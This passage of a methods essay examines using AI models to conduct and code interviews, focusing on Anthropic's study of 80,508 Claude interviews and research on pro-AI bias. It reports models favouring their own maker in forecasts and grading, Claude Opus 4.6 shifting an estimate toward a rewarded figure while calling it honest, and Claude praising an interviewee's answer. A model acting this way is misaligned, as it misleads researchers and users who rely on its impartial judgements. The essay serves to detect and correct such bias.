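The critics are right that no checklist can establish whether an interpretation is good. A team could satisfy an item on reflexivity with one stock sentence about its background. But the name of the model, the wording of the prompt and the division of work between model and researcher are facts that a reflexive researcher can report without measuring agreement or giving up her view of what a theme is. The signatories of the open letter against generative AI in reflexive research also have a reason to want these disclosures, because otherwise they cannot tell which published analyses used a model.

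## When the study is about AI

When the interviews are about AI, readers have even more reason to want to know which model coded them. The model is itself the kind of thing participants are judging, and the company that made it may gain from a favourable result. Interviews about an ordinary hospital rota don't raise this problem, but it would arise on the island if the hospital bought an AI program to draw up the rota and the researcher then asked a model from the same company whether the nurse was satisfied with it.

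### Claude interviews its users

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk about AI with Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 of these interviews, conducted in 70 languages with people in 159 countries. Claude asked a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Claude also sorted each interview by what the person wanted from AI, what they feared, what work they did and how they felt about AI overall. It then picked out quotations, which staff checked for identifying details.

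The most common hope was "professional excellence" (18.8 per cent) and the most common concern was unreliability (26.7 per cent). People's attitudes to AI were rated from 1 to 7, and 67 per cent of people were rated 5 or more, which the company counts as positive.

Anthropic cautions that the participants were active users who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns.

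Better coding cannot correct for who took part. People who had tried Claude and given up on it, or who refuse to use AI, were unlikely to participate, so the 67 per cent applies only to Claude users who were willing to be interviewed by Claude. In November and December 2025, Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov and weighted the results to match the population. In that survey, 48 per cent chose curing disease as one of their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. In the interviews, only 9.4 per cent had a main hope that fell under "societal transformation", the category that includes curing disease. Much of this gap probably comes from the questions. The survey let people choose three hopes from a list, while Claude asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", which invites a personal wish.

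The order of the questions also affects the sentiment score. Participants described a hope and said whether AI had brought it any closer before they reached the question about concerns. They were then asked whether AI could be developed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", which directs attention more to the future than to past harm. Someone with a serious complaint and few hopes could still have given several hopeful answers, and these count towards the score because it comes from the whole transcript. The company could have measured this effect by asking a random half of participants about their concerns first.

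Anthropic replies that the order cannot explain everything, because hopes and fears were more closely linked on some topics than others. People who valued emotional support from AI, for instance, were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. This is a good answer to the objection that the interview produced the mixed feelings, but it doesn't show that 67 per cent is the right figure.

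Claude's follow-up questions may also have encouraged enthusiasm. In *Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript that a participant appears to have posted online, the interviewee wishes for an assistant that would work without being asked. Claude answers, "That's a compelling vision", and asks about "the larger hope" behind it. Textbooks tell interviewers not to judge answers, and approval is a judgement. One transcript cannot show how often this happened, but Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity and moved on to family or free time only after Claude asked about their underlying hope. The question may have brought out what they really wanted, or prompted them to find a more admirable reason for wanting to be productive.

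According to Anthropic, Claude, the interviewer, could draw on earlier conversations with participants who had turned on its memory feature. The company also planned to use the answers to improve its products, which gave participants a reason to treat the interview as customer feedback.

### What the sentiment score leaves out

The blogger benn, quoting from the study's appendix in *Compacting*, reports that 112,846 people were interviewed. The company discarded about 32,000 interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", which left the 80,508 interviews in the study. Removing spam is sensible, but a very short answer can also come from someone who has little interest in AI or resents the question.

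Discarding these interviews could have changed the result substantially. About 53,900 of the remaining participants were positive. If none of the 32,338 discarded people were positive, the positive share of everyone interviewed would be 48 per cent, and if all of them were, it would be 76 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, and any spam should be left out of the count. To judge the effect, a reader would need to know how many of the discarded interviews were short and sincere, and what those people said.

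The treatment of neutral participants is also unclear. One chart puts the average rate of negative sentiment at 33 per cent. That and the 67 per cent who were positive add up to 100, so the chart seems to count people who scored 4, the middle of the scale, as negative. Readers cannot tell how many people were hostile and how many were undecided.

*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a second paper on the same interviews, shows how a scale can favour one answer. Claude rated how much more productive AI had made each person, often from passing remarks, on a scale where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. The average was 5.1. A scale with five levels for gains and one for losses cannot distinguish a small loss from a large one, so large losses pull the average down less than large gains push it up. Only 3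 per cent of people reported no gain or a loss, so a balanced scale would probably still have shown a benefit, but the figure of 5.1 means little by itself. The paper did use a balanced scale for speed, with 4 as no change.

Anthropic says in the paper that nobody asked participants directly about many of these matters, that Claude's inferences could be wrong, and that researchers should confirm the results with structured surveys. For 42 per cent of the interviews, Claude could not tell whether AI had affected productivity.

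### Where the categories came from

According to the passages benn quotes, the categories came from a "bottom-up clustering algorithm", which groups similar answers without a list fixed in advance. The topics therefore came largely from participants, but the category names may not have. In a report that consists mostly of categories and percentages, much of the interpretation is in those names.

Under "professional excellence", for example, the article quotes an American health worker who receives 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses. Since starting to use AI, this person says, "the pressure of documentation has been lifted", which leaves more patience for nurses and more time for families. The article defines the category in terms of strategic work and professional mastery, but another analyst could have coded the passage as "relief from an overloaded job". That name would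 suggest that the hospital has too much paperwork and lead a reader to ask why, whereas "professional excellence" suggests an ambitious worker with a useful tool.

The article does not report how often Claude's coding agreed with people's. The appendix, as benn quotes it, describes the classifiers as "hand-validated". For a 2025 study of about 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic hand-labelled some public conversations and revised its definitions until Claude and people agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. A similar figure for the interviews would be useful, but it would not rule out non-random error, such as reading critics' sarcasm literally.

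The definition of a category also changes the counts. Claude classified 27 per cent of people as worried about unreliability based on their answers to the question about concerns, but it found the same problem in 37 per cent when it looked anywhere in the interview.

### What the critics object to

Cotter and colleagues object that the company did not publish the instructions Claude used to produce its follow-up questions. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether Claude's approval of a "compelling vision" was accidental or designed. They also point out that an AI interviewer cannot consider how participants see it. When Cotter and colleagues interview students, they ask themselves how being professors affects what the students will say. Claude is in a similar position when it interviews its own users, and somebody at the company would have to ask that question for it.

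benn has a different worry. In the late 1990s the World Bank interviewed 60,000 people about poverty, with almost 400 people doing the work, and some of its researchers said that the experience had changed how they saw their own country. benn doubts that an organisation can be changed in this way by summaries of conversations it did not have. This is a criticism of what the company may have learned, more than of its percentages. It is still relevant to validity, since a researcher who has listened to a hundred people is more likely to notice that a category has the wrong name.

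The harshest criticism is flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, a blog post about the economics paper. It objects that the study recruited satisfied users and had them judge the product while using it, and concludes that every design choice biased the results in the same direction. Both objections are fair, but the conclusion goes too far, because the study reports plenty of unwelcome material. Participants raised an average of 2.3 concerns each, and the published quotations include a student in Japan who felt that Claude was drawing the line between the two of them and that even the student's opinions were no longer their own.

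People may also tell a machine things they would not tell a person. According to the appendix, again as quoted by benn, participants spoke of grief and money troubles more openly than the company's researchers were used to. Some independent evidence suggests that AI interviews can produce usable material when the subject is not AI. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview, with either a person or a small open model, about how students ask for help with their work. The model asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65 per cent more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, though the study was too small to rule out a substantial one. They limited the model to follow-up questions on a list of main questions that people had written, which makes an interviewer's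 influence easier to examine.

### Do models favour AI?

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models. They first asked the models for five recommendations on questions such as what to study or what kind of business to start. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually first. The researchers do not call this result a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list.

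In their second experiment, the researchers compared the models' salary estimates with actual pay for 2,004 American jobs, half of them in AI and half in closely matched work. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0 per cent on average and the others by 3.5 per cent. The researchers then took 495 matched pairs of jobs and swapped the titles, leaving the location, industry and other details unchanged. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10 per cent, whereas AI jobs actually paid only about 2.7 per cent more. In a third experiment, the models overestimated the number of degrees and certificates from AI programmes by about 28 per cent more than those from similar computing programmes. All 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI in both the salary and the degree experiments.

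In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favor the company that made them. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in one of six AI companies. The question was about the whole industry, so the company's name should not have changed the answer. Claude models gave a lower chance of a crash when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such shift for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher chance when the company was Google.

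A model might have taken this as a question about the company itself, so the researchers also asked one that was harder to read that way. The user showed the model a critical tweet about language models, with a company tagged at the end, and asked how likely any company was to use such models to build AI with general human-level abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 again favoured Anthropic, and Gemini again leaned against Google.

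None of these experiments tests interview coding. Coding should leave less room for a model's own preferences than forecasting a crash does, because the model works from a participant's words instead of having to supply an opinion. The closest test is another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models working as agents scored a file of written answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them to several. Claude gave higher scores to answers credited to an old Claude model than to those credited to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude's scores but not from those of OpenAI's agent. A team that has a model rate comments about named AI products is doing something similar, and any bias would probably affect the ambiguous comments most.

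Asking the model for its reasons is a poor way to detect the problem. In one test, researchers asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that a good cause would receive money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, called several estimates honest, and revised its figures until it reached 36 million. When asked about the AI bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the forecast.

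Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse by comparison, and many of the effects were small. The results give a team reason to test its own model on its own material, but they do not show how much bias it will find.

### Answers that participants write with AI

Participants who type their answers can have a model write or polish them. This is a problem in any online study, because polishing can remove a hesitation like the island nurse's "Well, some Sundays". The problem is worse in a study about AI, because people who like AI are presumably more likely to use it for their answers. The style of an answer then depends partly on the attitude the researcher is trying to measure.

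A model may also prefer answers written by a model. Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI bias* (2025) with 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had a description by a human and one by each of five models, including GPT-4. The same models then chose between a human's description and a model's. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges did so 36 per cent.

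Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether models preferred their own writing to that of other models. He compared choices in which a model judged its own text with those in which it judged another model's, adjusting for how attractive each model's text was and how strongly each model favoured model-written text in general. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6), so he could not distinguish it from zero. The study was large enough to have almost certainly detected a preference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he advises readers to consider this when weighing his analysis.

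All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies that he reviews disagree. In one, eight of 20 models favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Others found that models favoured text from their own model family by 3 to 12 points. The preference the five models shared is the more serious concern for interview research, because switching to another company's model would not remove it.

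A model's preference for AI-written answers could affect which participants a report quotes. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 participants have AI write their answers, and that 80 per cent of them are positive about AI, compared with 50 per cent of the other 700. Overall, 59 per cent are positive. If the model is twice as likely to select a quotation from an AI-written answer, 64 per cent of the quotations will come from participants who are positive about AI. The difference is modest, but readers remember quotations better than percentages. The quotations will also sound more alike than the full set of answers.

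Guven and colleagues call participants' use of AI a growing problem on online platforms, but give no rate. They avoided it by having the students come to campus and type in a room next to the interviewers, which also kept their study small. A team working online can ask participants at the end, without penalty, whether they used AI and for what, and can also ask for spoken answers. Anthropic's interview opened with a message that suggested dictation as an alternative to typing, according to a copy that someone posted online (*what the ai*).

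### Hiding names and changing models

The simplest safeguard against bias toward a company is to hide all company and product names, including the model's own, before the model codes the text. Anthropic removed the names of other companies' AI products from its interviews, but the published quotations still mention Claude. When someone praises Claude for a correct diagnosis, readers know which product is meant, while praise for a competitor reads as praise for AI in general. The same is true of complaints, so the selective removal could make Claude look better or worse.

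Hiding names has limits. A participant may describe a product so clearly that the model can guess which one it is. And if someone says that one company's model is honest and another's is not, the remark depends on the names, so a person should code it from the original.

Using models from several makers is a good second check. In the forecasts, Claude, GPT and Gemini responded differently to their makers' names, so if they disagree about a passage that mentions Anthropic, the researcher has a reason to reread it. Agreement is less informative because models can share a bias. All 11 models in the salary experiment favoured AI, and all five that Laurito and colleagues tested favoured model-written text.

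### A substitution test

Trabelsi and colleagues' swap of job titles suggests a way to test for a bias that all models share. A research team can replace "AI" in a passage with the name of another technology, change nothing else, and code the passage again.

Suppose an AI program produces the hospital's new rota, and the team has 240 passages in which nurses talk about it. The team creates a second version of the passages that replaces the AI with a spreadsheet, so "The AI rota is wonderful" becomes "The spreadsheet rota is wonderful." It sets aside 40 passages that would make no sense after the change, such as a complaint that the program had talked back. It makes the same replacement in the prompt and the codebook, then has the model code each version in a separate conversation so that it cannot compare them. The invented results for the other 200 passages are as follows.

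| | "Spreadsheet" version: satisfied | "Spreadsheet" version: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" version: satisfied | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| "AI" version: not satisfied | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The model codes 65 per cent of the 200 passages as satisfied when they are about AI and 56 per cent when they are about a spreadsheet, a gap of 9 points (95 per cent interval about 3 to 15). The code changed in 34 passages, of which 26 were coded as satisfied only in the AI version and 8 only in the spreadsheet version. If the word made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

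The team should also code the unchanged passages a second time. If 10 of them change code, five in each direction, the model's coding is somewhat unstable but doesn't favor either code, and about 10 of the 34 changes may be due to this random variation rather than bias.

The test shows that the word affects the coding, but it doesn't show which version is right. If a nurse said earlier that she distrusts computers, for example, "AI" is useful context for her praise. People therefore need to read the 34 passages, first with the technology hidden and then in full, and listen to the recordings where the tone is unclear. If they usually prefer the code given to the spreadsheet version, the team should hide the technology and recode everything.

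The team set aside 40 passages on what is special about AI, such as making things up or sounding human. This seriously limits the test, because a model's bias could be strongest in those passages. The test also misses any error that is the same in both versions, such as taking the nurse's "wonderful" literally.

### Sampling by attitude and declaring interests

Reference coding can cover the passages that the substitution test leaves out if the sample contains enough critics of AI. In a study where 5 per cent of participants are hostile to AI, a random sample of 600 interviews would include about 30 critics, too few to estimate the model's error rate for them precisely. The team can instead sample 200 people who favour AI, 200 who are undecided and 200 who oppose it, and calculate the model's error rate for each group. It should group participants by their answers to a simple question asked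 before the interview, because grouping them by the model's own sentiment score would put the critics it had misread in the wrong group. If the team later corrects the totals, it has to allow for the critics' higher chance of selection.

This does not make up for the absence of critics who declined to take part. The human coders may also feel strongly for or against AI, so the team should choose coders with different views and have them write down what they expect to find.

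Researchers should also declare any ties to AI companies, which GUIDE-LLM covers in its item on competing interests. A declaration gives readers reason to check the study more closely, but it does not correct any bias. For example, Claude's forecasts often favoured Anthropic even when its output had mentioned the conflict of interest.

### Giving outsiders access

A company with a stake in a study's findings can let outside researchers design the study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which the company gave three outside groups a way to study how people use Claude: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

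The agreements limited Anthropic's right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could publish results that embarrassed the company. Accuracy is the ground for review most open to abuse, because a company could call an unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic says it asked only for corrections to how the groups described its method.

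The researchers never saw the Claude conversations they studied. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. Claude answered these for every conversation, and the researchers received categories and totals. They chose their questions and drew their conclusions independently, but Anthropic's own model read all the conversations. The groups tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company removed all the results for one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. It also removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the other open-ended categories in each study, and told the researchers why.

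The appendix describes a bias in Claude's coding that makes Claude look worse, which few critics would have predicted. When researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in each conversation, it will find one even if nothing went wrong, and its category names tend to make minor problems sound serious. For instance, ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Part of the cause is an instruction that favours clear descriptions of harm, so the direction of a bias can depend on the prompt as well as on the company's interests. Anthropic advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable", and not to treat the size of these categories as a measure of how common a harm is. It had checked how accurately the method identifies conversation topics, but not how accurately it judges the model's behaviour.

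The Stanford group, which has published its results, found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed the Oxford and METR reports as unfinished. The company chose groups it already knew and paid for the analysis. That is understandable in a pilot, but a wider programme would need to include researchers it had no reason to trust.

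The pilot did not include the 80,508 interviews. Publishing them in full would be risky, because outsiders have already identified some of the scientists in Anthropic's earlier set of 1,250. It would be safer to let a few approved researchers use Anthropic's own computers to read a random sample of the transcripts, including some of the 32,000 that the company discarded. They could code the sample by hand without seeing Claude's answers, then have another company's model code it with all product names hidden.
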